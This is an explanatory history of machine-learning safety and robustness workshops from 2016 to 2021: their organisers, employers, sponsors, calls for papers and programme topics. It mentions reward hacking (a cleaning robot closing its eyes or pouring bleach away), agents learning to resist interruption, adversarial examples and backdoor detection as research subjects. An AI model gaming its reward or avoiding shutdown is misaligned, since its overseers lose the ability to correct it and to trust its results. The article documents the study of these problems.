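# Robustness, uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning workshops at machine learning conferences, 2018–2021

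## What is a conference workshop, and how had safety reached them before 2018?

Between 2018 and 2021, research that its authors described as safety work reached the main machine learning conferences largely through workshops. A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers, call for papers and light review, usually without formal proceedings. Some workshops in those years covered safe machine learning in general, some covered uncertainty and robustness in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and others covered systems that have to make decisions without doing harm. For each workshop, a small group of organisers wrote down which problems belonged to the subject. It is hard to tell whether those descriptions settled what counted as safety or only grouped papers that people were already writing.

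Three conferences matter here. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) began in 1987 and meets each December. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) began in 1980 and usually meets in July. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) began in 2013 and meets in late April or May. A paper at one of them carries roughly the weight of a good journal article in other sciences. ICLR's *Call For Workshop Proposals* (2018) introduced workshops in the present sense for the 2019 meeting, so *Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance*, held there that May, was among ICLR's first.

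### How a workshop comes about

A handful of researchers propose a workshop to the conference. In its call for workshops, NeurIPS (2019) expected proposals of around three pages, with a summary of the topic, a tentative schedule, the likely speakers and short biographies of the organisers. Proposers had to list the problems they wanted solved and explain why each mattered. The workshop chairs appointed reviewers to assess the proposals in writing, then chose workshops by discussion rather than by simply adding up scores. They wanted a topical problem, good speakers, diverse organisers and plenty of time for debate. They gave workshops no credit for having run before.

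These rules gave organisers considerable influence over how their subject was defined. When several strong proposals covered similar ground, the chairs picked one and let its organisers decide whether to merge with the others. A topic could therefore have a single description that year, written by a few people. Organisers could not give talks at their own workshop, and NeurIPS asked them to stay out of decisions on papers from their own institutions. They shaped the workshop through the call for papers, the choice of invited speakers and decisions on the other papers.

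Workshop papers get a much lighter review than main conference papers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes the main conference's process. In 2016, 3,242 reviewers and 100 area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) handled 2,425 submissions. Most papers went to six reviewers, who did not know the authors' names and gave separate scores for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Authors could respond to the reviews before pairs of area chairs made the decisions. They accepted 568 papers, a little under a quarter. By 2021 submissions had grown to 9,122, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), and the acceptance rate was still 25.6%.

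Workshops set their own submission and review rules, which varied. In the workshop book for NIPS (2016), the organisers of a workshop on 3D deep learning promised three anonymous reviews for full papers, but a simpler check by the committee for four-page abstracts. A health workshop at the same conference asked for two-page abstracts. Later, NeurIPS (2021) told organisers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews, with nobody reading more than three papers. It did not ask for area chairs or a round of author replies.

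Workshops do not usually publish accepted papers in a volume. The organisers of *Machine Learning with Guarantees*, a workshop at NeurIPS 2019, put abstracts and posters on a website instead and offered travel grants to presenters. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) states that papers at all NeurIPS workshops are now non-archival, meaning they do not appear in the proceedings.

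Much of a workshop's attraction is that its papers are non-archival. They can generally still be submitted to a conference or journal, so researchers can get comments on unfinished work without giving up later publication. NeurIPS wanted workshops to be used this way, and told organisers to discourage work that had already appeared at machine learning conferences. Workshops can also bring recognition to a young subject. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored a 2016 workshop on reliability and wrote afterwards that such meetings "embed safety in the wider field". It counted 29 papers there. CSER had reason to be pleased with an event it sponsored, and 29 papers is few compared with the main conference's 568, but nobody could have filled a room at the main conference with papers on reliability alone.

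Competition for the slots has since become severe. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, and ICLR (2026) accepted 40 from 135. A NeurIPS workshop proposal is now slightly less likely to be accepted than a main-conference paper was in 2021.

### The vocabulary of the calls

Workshop organisers addressed their calls for papers to specialists and did not explain basic terms. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples, called training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser that was trained on clean recordings and does much worse when transcribing noisy ones.

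An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data. Amodei and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. A single input can be OOD, whereas distribution shift is a change in the data as a whole.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the speech recogniser marks a thousand words as "90% sure". If about 900 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 600 are, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. One that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is often wrong, but a person can work with it because its confidence is reliable. Confident errors are more dangerous because nobody thinks to check them. Amodei and colleagues mention a wrong medical diagnosis made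 with such high confidence that it isn't flagged for human review.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. An attacker might change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the model labels it a truck. A model that handles random noise well may still fail on adversarial examples, because the attacker searches for changes that cause errors.

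Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game, the agent is the program that plays, the reward is the points it scores, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick a move in each situation. Nobody shows the agent the right moves, so it has to try things, including bad ones. A bad move in a game may only lose a few points, but it can cause a crash when the agent is flying a helicopter.

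### Accidents and their five causes

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. It is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system built for it causes unexpected harm. The definition excludes deliberate attacks and misuse. It also excludes privacy and fairness, which the paper lists as related problems that deserve their own work.

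Amodei and colleagues sort five research problems by where the design went wrong. In two of them, the designer specified the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would produce harmful results.

- **Avoiding negative side effects.** A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase standing in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but not for every breakable thing in the building. Penalising all change to the room goes too far, since the robot would then try to stop other people from changing it as well. A better comparison is with what would have happened had the robot stayed passive, though it is unclear what "passive" means for a robot that is already holding something heavy.
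- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The agent satisfies the letter of the objective and defeats its purpose. If the reward is for seeing no mess, the robot can close its eyes. If the measure of cleaning is how much bleach it uses, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when the designer has a good way to judge its work but cannot practically use it often. A person who spent hours inspecting the office could say whether the robot had done well. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which only partly match that judgement. Amodei and colleagues suggest experiments in which the agent sees its reward on a random tenth of its attempts and must learn nearly as fast as if it saw its reward every time.

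The last two problems arise even when the objective is correct.

- **Safe exploration** is learning by trial and error without causing serious harm during the trials. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. That works while the dangers are few and known in advance.
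- **Robustness to distributional shift** concerns the robot whose habits, learned in an office, are dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on the new data and also knows when it is performing badly. The first demand is close to what later organisers called robustness, and the second to what they called uncertainty.

Amodei and colleagues chose this framing because public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents, which they thought could lead to needless speculation. They preferred problems "ready for experimentation today". Of the five, safe exploration and distribution shift already had a sizeable literature, as the paper acknowledges, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. A call for safety papers at that point was therefore likely to draw more work on exploration and distribution shift, even if it invited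 work on all five.

### Reliability in 2016, alignment in 2017

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors and then at Stanford, was also organising workshops. In April 2016, before the paper appeared, he sent out the call for the first one, *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (Steinhardt, 2016). It was planned for ICML that June and was to cover three aspects of reliability: robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Two of the six organisers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the safety of very advanced AI, and the others held university posts. In the call, the organisers asked how anyone can be confident that a system which performed well in the past will go on doing so, giving self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples.

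The second edition met at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. For this one Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, named five aspects:

- Robustness covered novel or hostile inputs, corrupted training data and models whose assumptions do not fit.
- Awareness meant that a system should recognise its own limits and signal when its predictions are no longer reliable.
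- Adaptation was about detecting large changes in the environment and adjusting to them.
- Value learning asked how a system can learn what its users value, and how it should act while unsure about it.
- Monitoring was about helping people judge whether a large system is still working.

The programme abstract for NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in December lists four of the five topics (robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring) and omits value learning without explanation. The idea still came up that day, in Anca Dragan's talk "Learning Reliable Objectives". Most of the programme in the NIPS workshop book was closer to engineering and security: a scoring rubric for machine learning systems in production, exploitable bugs in machine learning software, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a debugger. The 2017 edition, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*,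 kept robustness, awareness and adaptation, and included monitoring only in a remark about human factors.

The reliability workshop gave adversaries more prominence than *Concrete Problems*, which treated security as a related subject and discussed adversarial examples mainly as one way for an agent to fool a learned reward. The workshop's organisers put adversaries first in their list of what a robust system must withstand, and treated both an attack and a change in the weather as tests of robustness.

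*Aligned Artificial Intelligence* met at NIPS on 9 December 2017, exactly a year after the Barcelona workshop. Three of its five organisers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, had also organised the earlier one. This time the organisers started from a different concern, that an autonomous agent has to be aligned with the objectives of its stakeholders, meaning its users and society at large. Misaligned incentives are a common problem with human agents, and the organisers expected similar problems with artificial ones. Reinforcement learning agents were already "hacking" their rewards. The organisers set three challenges: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable AI systems, and coping with limited reasoning and missing information, for instance when a user makes mistakes or leaves something out of the instructions.

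One call was about whether a system would continue to perform well, which assumes that somebody has already decided what performing well means. The alignment organisers questioned that decision. Better data might fix a speech recogniser that fails on a noisy street, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because its goal was badly defined.

Alignment and reliability still overlapped heavily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed distribution shift, misspecified models and adversarial data under reliable systems, which nearly matches the 2016 programme's entry for robustness. Their description of alignment could include all of reliability, but the reliability programme could not include alignment to the same extent once value learning had dropped off its list.

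Some research fitted either heading with little change. Ian Goodfellow spoke at both workshops, on adversarial examples and adversarial training in 2016 and on "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI" in 2017. Both programmes also included a contributed talk on robust covariate shift, where covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Other talks from 2017 are hard to imagine at the 2016 workshop. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, Jan Leike on learning reward functions, and Gillian Hadfield on the lessons of incomplete contracts for alignment.

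By the end of 2017 the same people had written both descriptions, so the two labels do not mark separate camps, one practical and one worried about the distant future. NIPS (2016) told proposers in its call that it would not pay workshop speakers' travel costs, and some organisers looked for money elsewhere. For the 2016 reliability workshop, Steinhardt thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, along with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER, a centre devoted to existential risk, therefore helped to pay for a day about debugging, collision avoidance and noisy data. Most of the workshop's organisers used the word "alignment" a year later.

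## Which workshops were held, and who ran and paid for them?

In August 2018, eight months after the alignment workshop, two related workshops met on the same day at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a smaller meeting than NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (UAI, 2018). The organisers of *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* wrote that neural networks can be remarkably accurate but fail when training data is scarce or noisy, or when they receive OOD inputs. They argued that a model should represent its uncertainty accurately if someone is going to act on its predictions. The organisers of *Safety, Risk and Uncertainty in RL* wrote that, besides collecting reward, an agent may need to avoid uncertain outcomes or behave in ways that the people around it expect. The two workshops had no organisers in common, and only the second workshop's description contains the word "safety".

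The larger conferences held workshops on both subjects the following year. The first was *Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance* (SafeML), at ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. In the call, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* (2019), the organisers invited researchers in reinforcement learning, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property), value alignment, fairness and security. One of the organisers, Krakovna (2019), reported in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that about 100 people came.

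*Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (UDL) first met at ICML in Long Beach on 14 June 2019. The organisers' call, ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), gave the example of a network that has learned to classify handwritten digits and makes confident predictions about pictures of cats. The 2020 and 2021 calls also used the cat example. NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* (2019) followed in December, with applications in self-driving cars, power systems, health care and finance in mind.

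The later workshops met online because of the pandemic. *ICML 2020 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) extended its submission deadline from 22 May to 14 June. The third UDL workshop was ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021). That August, Marek (2021), presumably the organiser Marek Petrik, sent out the call for the December *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop on Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems*, on control systems that learn from data, from shop recommendations to robots.

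In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues described their ICLR workshop of May 2021 as making "the first attempts" to join two communities, researchers who studied attacks on models and researchers who studied constraints that a safe system must satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. The claim to be first is doubtful, because the reliability workshops of 2016 had treated hostile inputs and ordinary change together, and SafeML's organisers had invited security researchers in 2019.

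| Date | Workshop | Organisers and their employers | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2018 | Uncertainty in Deep Learning, UAI | Andrew Wilson (Cornell), Balaji Lakshminarayanan (DeepMind), Dustin Tran (Columbia and Google), Matt Hoffman (Google) | Rigorous treatment of uncertainty in deep learning models |
| 6 May 2019 | SafeML, ICLR | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang (all DeepMind), Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge), Andrew Trask (Oxford), Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich), Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute) | Specification, robustness and assurance, for today's systems and more advanced ones |
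| 14 June 2019 | UDL, ICML | Yixuan (Sharon) Li (Facebook AI), Lakshminarayanan (DeepMind), Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), Justin Gilmer (Google Brain) | Deep networks robust enough for real-world use, with reliable confidence |
| 13 December 2019 | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making, NeurIPS | Yinlam Chow (Google Research), Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (Facebook AI Research), Shie Mannor (Technion), Marek Petrik (New Hampshire), Yisong Yue (Caltech) | Safe interaction and good performance despite noise, change and faulty models |
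| 17 or 18 July 2020 | UDL, ICML | Li, Hendrycks, Jasper Snoek, Dietterich, Lakshminarayanan (no employers in the call) | Correcting the instabilities of deep networks |
| 7 May 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR | Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein, Dawn Song (no employers in the programme) | Principles for building systems that are both secure and safe |
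| 23 July 2021 | UDL, ICML | Lakshminarayanan and Snoek (Google Brain), Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Li (Wisconsin-Madison), Chiappa (DeepMind), Dietterich (Oregon State), Sebastian Nowozin (Microsoft Research) | Robust and reliable deep learning |
| December 2021 | Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems, NeurIPS | Ashwin Balakrishna, Brijen Thananjeyan and Daniel Brown (all UC Berkeley), Sylvia Herbert (UC San Diego), Petrik (New Hampshire), Melanie Zeilinger (ETH Zürich) | Control systems that learn from data and are safe enough to deploy |

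Other workshops covered related topics. *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, also at ICLR in 2019, was about finding systematic mistakes in a model before anyone uses it to decide on jobs, bail, parole or loans. Its organisers described such mistakes as a safety challenge (ICLR, 2019). *Machine Learning with Guarantees* (2019), held at NeurIPS the day after the decision-making workshop in Vancouver, was about mathematical bounds on how accurate, fair, private or resistant to attack a model will be. *Deployable Decision Making in Embodied Systems* (2021), a NeurIPS workshop on robotics, had safe learning as one of its two themes.

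Each of these workshops ran alongside others at the same conference. The workshop book of ICML (2019) lists 31 workshops over two days, sixteen of them on the same day as UDL. One of the sixteen was on the security and privacy of machine learning, so a researcher with a paper on adversarial examples had two suitable workshops that day but could attend only one at a time.

### Where the organisers worked

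Four of SafeML's eight organisers were at DeepMind, a London laboratory. The counts below combine Google and DeepMind because Alphabet owns both. Two organisers in the table above had joint posts. The counts treat Tran, who was at both Columbia and Google, as a Google employee. Neither of Weller's posts was at a company, so they don't affect the counts.

| Workshop | Organisers | Google or DeepMind | Another company | Universities and public institutes only |
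|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in Deep Learning, 2018 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SafeML, 2019 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| UDL, 2019 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and Robustness in Decision-making, 2019 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| UDL, 2021 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe and Robust Control, 2021 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At least two of the five organisers of UDL in 2020 were probably Google employees. This is inferred from the biographies for a lecture by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, in *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, which place all three at Google Brain and already mention the 2020 workshop. Hendrycks and Dietterich had the same university posts in 2019 and 2021. Li was moving from Facebook to Wisconsin.

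Companies employed 16 of the 35 organisers whose employers are known, and Google and DeepMind employed 13 of those 16. The company share was highest at workshops on uncertainty in neural networks. It was zero at the 2021 control workshop, where half the organisers came from Berkeley.

Employees who organised SafeML weren't necessarily carrying out their employers' wishes, and the workshop's reviewers were a much more mixed group than its organisers. The workshop site, ICLR (2019), lists 44 reviewers. Seven were at DeepMind, three at OpenAI and two at Google Brain, and most of the rest were at universities, including six at Berkeley. Still, the organisers wrote the call for papers, and half of them were DeepMind researchers.

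### Who moved between workshops

Lakshminarayanan organised four of the eight workshops, the one at UAI and all three UDLs. Li, Hendrycks and Dietterich organised every UDL, and Snoek the last two. Lakshminarayanan's lecture biography lists the 2018, 2019 and 2020 meetings as one series on uncertainty and robustness, although the UAI title did not include the word "robustness". Tran returned in 2021 as the first invited speaker, according to the programme in Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues' *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. UDL in effect had a standing committee with a few changes each year, and it kept its name, its example and much of its wording.

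Chiappa is the only organiser who worked on more than one line of workshops, SafeML in 2019 and UDL in 2021. UDL's description changed slightly in 2021. In 2019 and 2020 the organisers hoped for models that "reliably predict" in open environments, and neither call used any form of the word "safe". In 2021 they wanted models "safely deployed" in those environments. Chiappa may have had nothing to do with the change, since Nowozin was also new and any of the seven organisers could have made it.

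The two decision-making workshops at NeurIPS were less closely connected, and only Petrik organised both. Mannor was an organiser in 2019 and a speaker and panellist in 2021. *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, the 2019 programme by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, lists a Daniel S. Brown among its many poster presenters, and Brown was an organiser in 2021. Emma Brunskill, who had helped run the reinforcement learning workshop at UAI in 2018, was a panellist in 2021.

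People from the 2017 alignment workshop took part mostly as guests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of its organisers, was an invited speaker on value alignment at SafeML. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell sat on both panels at the control workshop, according to its programme, *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues). On the first, *Safe RL Panel Discussion* (Garg, Petrik and colleagues, 2021), Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher, discussed "safe RL" as a common subject with Petrik and Mannor, two organisers of the 2019 workshop on robust decisions.

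SafeML had the strongest ties to the 2017 workshop. David Krueger, who had organised that workshop with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave a contributed talk at SafeML. Jacob Steinhardt, another 2017 organiser, reviewed papers, as did three of the 2017 speakers, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Gillian Hadfield. Some people from SafeML later took part in the decision-making workshops. Krakovna presented a poster in December 2019, and Rohin Shah, a SafeML reviewer, gave an invited talk in 2021. None of them spoke at UDL in 2021.

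No organiser of a UDL workshop helped to run either decision-making workshop. This is a little surprising, because the two groups shared much of their vocabulary and were both concerned with robustness, misspecified models and self-driving cars. But people generally organise workshops with colleagues they already know, and the UDL organisers came from research on neural networks that classify images, while the others came from reinforcement learning, control and operations research.

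The organisers of the 2021 security workshop did not help run the other seven. Their workshop belonged to a separate series. In ICLR's *Related Workshops*, a later organising committee traced that series from *Machine Learning and Computer Security* at NeurIPS 2017 through ICML 2019 and another ICLR workshop in 2020. The organisers of the ICML 2019 workshop included Steinhardt and, going by surnames alone, probably Bo Li and Dawn Song. Steinhardt was also one of the six organisers of *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, with affiliations at the Open Philanthropy Project and OpenAI. Both workshops fall outside the eight main ones, so looking only at those eight understates how active Steinhardt remained.

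It was normal for people to attend and publish at both the security workshop and the others, though few organised both. Hendrycks had a paper at the security workshop with Bo Li and Song on moral scenarios for reinforcement learning agents, and Weller was an author of another. Catherine Olsson, who had been listed as a speaker or panellist at SafeML, joined the closing panel. Goldstein, one of the security workshop's organisers, was also an author of a paper at the control workshop that December.

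### Who paid

Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards at the first *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop (UDL), held at ICML in 2019. The organisers credited both companies on the workshop's site without giving an amount. Two of the five organisers worked for those companies.

SafeML had sponsors, whom Krakovna thanked afterwards without naming them. The call has a heading for sponsors with no names under it, and the text of the workshop's site doesn't name any either. DeepMind is the obvious guess, because half the organising committee worked there and it paid for awards at UDL five weeks later, but none of these three sources confirms it.

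The best-documented funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had helped to fund the 2016 reliability workshop. It recommended $3,000 for the 2021 security workshop. The organisers wrote on their site, ICLR (2021), that the funding covered $1,000 for the best paper, $500 for an honourable mention, and free conference registration for 25 people, whom they listed. If the $3,000 was all they had, that left $60 for each registration. One of the 25 was a researcher from DeepMind and one was from Fujitsu, but most were at universities.

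Open Philanthropy had made similar grants before:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 to Stanford University for *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, the 2017 workshop at the head of the security line.
- For GoalsRL, a 2018 workshop on specifying goals in reinforcement learning, the award was $7,500 towards travel and registration, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes Open Philanthropy's grants.
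- Open Philanthropy recommended $3,500 for best-paper prizes at *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the online ICLR workshop of 2020.

The four grants total $20,771, which is very little for a large foundation. Open Philanthropy classified all four under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. GoalsRL fits that heading easily, since a badly specified goal is a central worry about powerful agents. The security workshops fit less obviously. In 2021 the $1,000 prize went to a paper on fairness and robustness in federated learning, which means training a model across many devices without pooling their data, and the $500 prize went to a benchmark for adversarial robustness. Neither title mentions advanced AI. Open Philanthropy may have thought that methods for today's models would carry over to advanced AI, or it may have wanted to build a community, but the grant pages are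 too short to tell.

OpenAI and Google sponsored *Debugging Machine Learning Models*. The published calls and sites list no sponsor for the 2019 decision-making workshop, the 2020 and 2021 UDL workshops, or the 2021 control workshop. Those held online may have needed little money, since they had no flights to pay for. In the documented cases, sponsorship paid for flights, registrations and prizes.

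### SafeAI, at a different kind of conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a conference that covers all of AI, including planning, logic and robotics as well as machine learning. The conference's safety workshop, SafeAI, met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, just over three months before SafeML.

SafeAI's organisers called safety a "design principle" in *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* and wanted to consider engineering "jointly with the ethical and legal issues". They thought that engineers designing a system should face disputed questions about how safe it must be, whose ethical standards apply, and who is liable when it fails. Their topics included accountability and liability, safety standards and certification, checks on a system while it runs, and experience from industries where failures can kill. None of the eight main workshops invited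 work on liability, standards or certification in its call. SafeML did accept one paper on regulation, which proposed markets in regulatory services. Krakovna counted it under long-term safety.

SafeAI's organisers were just as interested in the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their list of topics includes negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, and omits only safe exploration. It also includes corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it, and the safety of artificial general intelligence. SafeAI's call was therefore wider than SafeML's, with more about both present-day certification and hypothetical future systems.

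Of the five organisers, Huáscar Espinoza was at CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen was at the defence company Lockheed Martin. The other three were at universities in Cambridge, Liverpool and Valencia. None worked at Google, DeepMind or Facebook. CSER reported in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that it was a co-organiser.

SafeAI also published its papers. Authors could submit full papers of six to eight pages, and two or three reviewers read each one. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019) put the volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, online a week before the meeting. SafeML's organisers asked for four pages and published no proceedings. An engineer or lawyer with no plans to submit to ICLR later probably valued a permanent publication more than the freedom to publish the same work again.

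The 22 papers covered a narrower range of topics than the call for papers. The sessions were on safe planning, new paradigms in AI and AGI safety, automated driving, safety requirements and adversarial machine learning. No session was devoted to law, liability or policy, although a paper or two in other sessions may have covered them. Francesca Rossi of IBM gave a keynote on "Ethically Bounded AI", but an IBM team won the prize for best paper with work that would have suited any of the security workshops. It was about detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training.

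Four of the five organisers also helped edit *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), as did Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The proceedings came from a sister workshop held that August in Macao at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. CSER sponsored the workshop, and this time one session covered value alignment, ethics and bias.

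SafeAI was connected to the machine learning conferences through individuals who took part in both. Xiaowei Huang, one of its organisers, reviewed for SafeML and sat on the programme committee of *Debugging Machine Learning Models*. Ian Goodfellow gave an invited talk in Honolulu called "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety" and spoke on adversarial examples again at SafeML in May. He had already presented this line of research at the reliability workshop of 2016 and the alignment workshop of 2017, and each of the four workshops described its subject differently.

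## How did the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop try to join near-term and long-term safety?

Krakovna said that one of SafeML's main goals was to bring together two groups of researchers. One worked on what people then called near-term safety, the problems of existing systems, such as a classifier that fails on altered images. The other worked on long-term safety, the problems they expected from much more capable systems.

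The organisers grouped safety problems by what goes wrong in a system, regardless of how advanced it is. A biased lending model and a future agent that games its reward could therefore come under one heading. In ICLR's abstract of the workshop, they justified this grouping by saying they expected many current problems to get worse as systems improve, for instance because a more capable system finds cleverer ways to exploit a badly chosen objective. If they were right, solving such a problem for today's models would be a start on solving it for later ones. They did not argue for this expectation in the abstract, and the workshop's panellists had some doubts.

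### Specification, robustness and assurance

The organisers took their three categories from Ortega and colleagues (2018). Specification means defining what a system is meant to do, including its reward or objective. Robustness means continuing to work under changed, noisy or hostile conditions. Assurance covers monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during use.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes, which is a specification failure, and one that learns behavior in an office that is dangerous on a factory floor, which is a robustness failure. Assurance concerns whether the robot's owners can notice either failure and stop it.

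| Area | Topic in the call | What the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | How can systems avoid exploiting gaps between the stated reward and the intended one? |
| Specification | Side effects | How can an agent have a reason to avoid needless disruption, without new bad incentives? |
| Specification | Fairness | How can designers keep prejudice and uneven sampling in the data out of a system's decisions? |
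| Robustness | Adaptation | How can a system detect that its surroundings have changed, and what should it do then? |
| Robustness | Verification | How can anyone prove useful properties of large systems? |
| Robustness | Worst-case robustness | Can training rule out extremely bad performance, or at least limit its probability? |
| Robustness | Safe exploration | Can an RL agent avoid catastrophe even while it is still learning? |
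| Assurance | Interpretability | How can people tell, before wide use, whether a system works as intended? |
| Assurance | Monitoring | How can people check a large system in operation and find its faults? |
| Assurance | Privacy | How can a trained system avoid revealing sensitive facts about people in its training data? |
| Assurance | Interruptibility | How can a system behave safely when somebody may shut it down? |

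Krakovna's report adds a twelfth topic, preference learning (working out what people want), under specification. Four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems* are easy to recognise in the table, but scalable oversight is missing. The table also includes fairness and privacy, which that paper had left to others.

Unfair decisions, like reward hacking, can result from giving a system the wrong objective. A bank that trains a model on its past lending decisions is in effect giving it the task of repeating them. If the bank's staff used to turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood, a model that does the same has learned its task perfectly, and better training won't help. An ICML tutorial, also called *Safe Machine Learning*, likewise listed historical bias in a dataset as one way for a system to end up with a surrogate for the objective that people wanted.

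The organisers could also have put interruptibility under specification, because flawed incentives can lead an agent to resist interruption. An agent that collects reward only while running loses reward when a supervisor interrupts it, so it may learn to avoid interruptions. The organisers presumably chose assurance because an off switch is a means of control, and an owner needs it most when the specification is already wrong.

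### The talks and the panels

The programme had one invited and one contributed talk for each area. On specification, Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about value alignment using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from a person's behaviour. David Krueger then presented a paper on systems that change their own task.

Ian Goodfellow and Avraham Ruderman gave the robustness talks. Goodfellow spoke about defences and threat models for adversarial examples, and Ruderman about searching for the situations in which a trained agent does worst. Ruderman and colleagues had found agents that failed to reach the goal in simple mazes. On assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy, especially in practical applications. Beomsu Kim explained why training a network on adversarial examples makes it easier to interpret the network's gradients,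 which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

Krueger's paper and Hadfield-Menell's subject both belonged to long-term safety, so a third of the talks were about it. Both of these talks were on specification, and the robustness and assurance talks included no long-term work, although the scheme was supposed to mix near-term and long-term work within each area.

Hadfield-Menell and Rudin joined Catherine Olsson and Himabindu Lakkaraju on the first panel, whose topic ICLR's *Panel* (2019) lists as overlaps between research areas. According to Krakovna, the panel's main conclusion was that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem. The panellists also linked adversarial examples to value alignment. An agent in training searches for behaviour that scores well, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool a classifier. Reward gaming then amounts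 to finding an adversarial example for the reward function, and methods that protect a classifier might also protect a reward function.

Participants in the discussion also warned that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, their solutions might not transfer, because some near-term solutions may not be general enough to help with value alignment. For example, a defence against adversarial examples that relies on changes to pixels being small might not work for an agent that can move around a building, because nothing obvious limits such an agent to small changes.

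According to ICLR's listing, Goodfellow, Rohin Shah and Ray Jiang discussed research priorities with Krakovna on the second panel. They wanted more work on adversarial examples with realistic threat models, better cybersecurity, and definitions of fairness that drew more on social science. They also asked for complex environments for testing value alignment. One suggestion was to have an agent build something new in Minecraft without touching what was already there. This would test for side effects, which none of the accepted papers mentioned in their titles.

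### What the 35 papers were about

Krakovna counted the accepted papers by subject. The first row of the table is long-term work and the other 30 papers are near-term.

| Subject | Papers | Share of all 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 | 14% |
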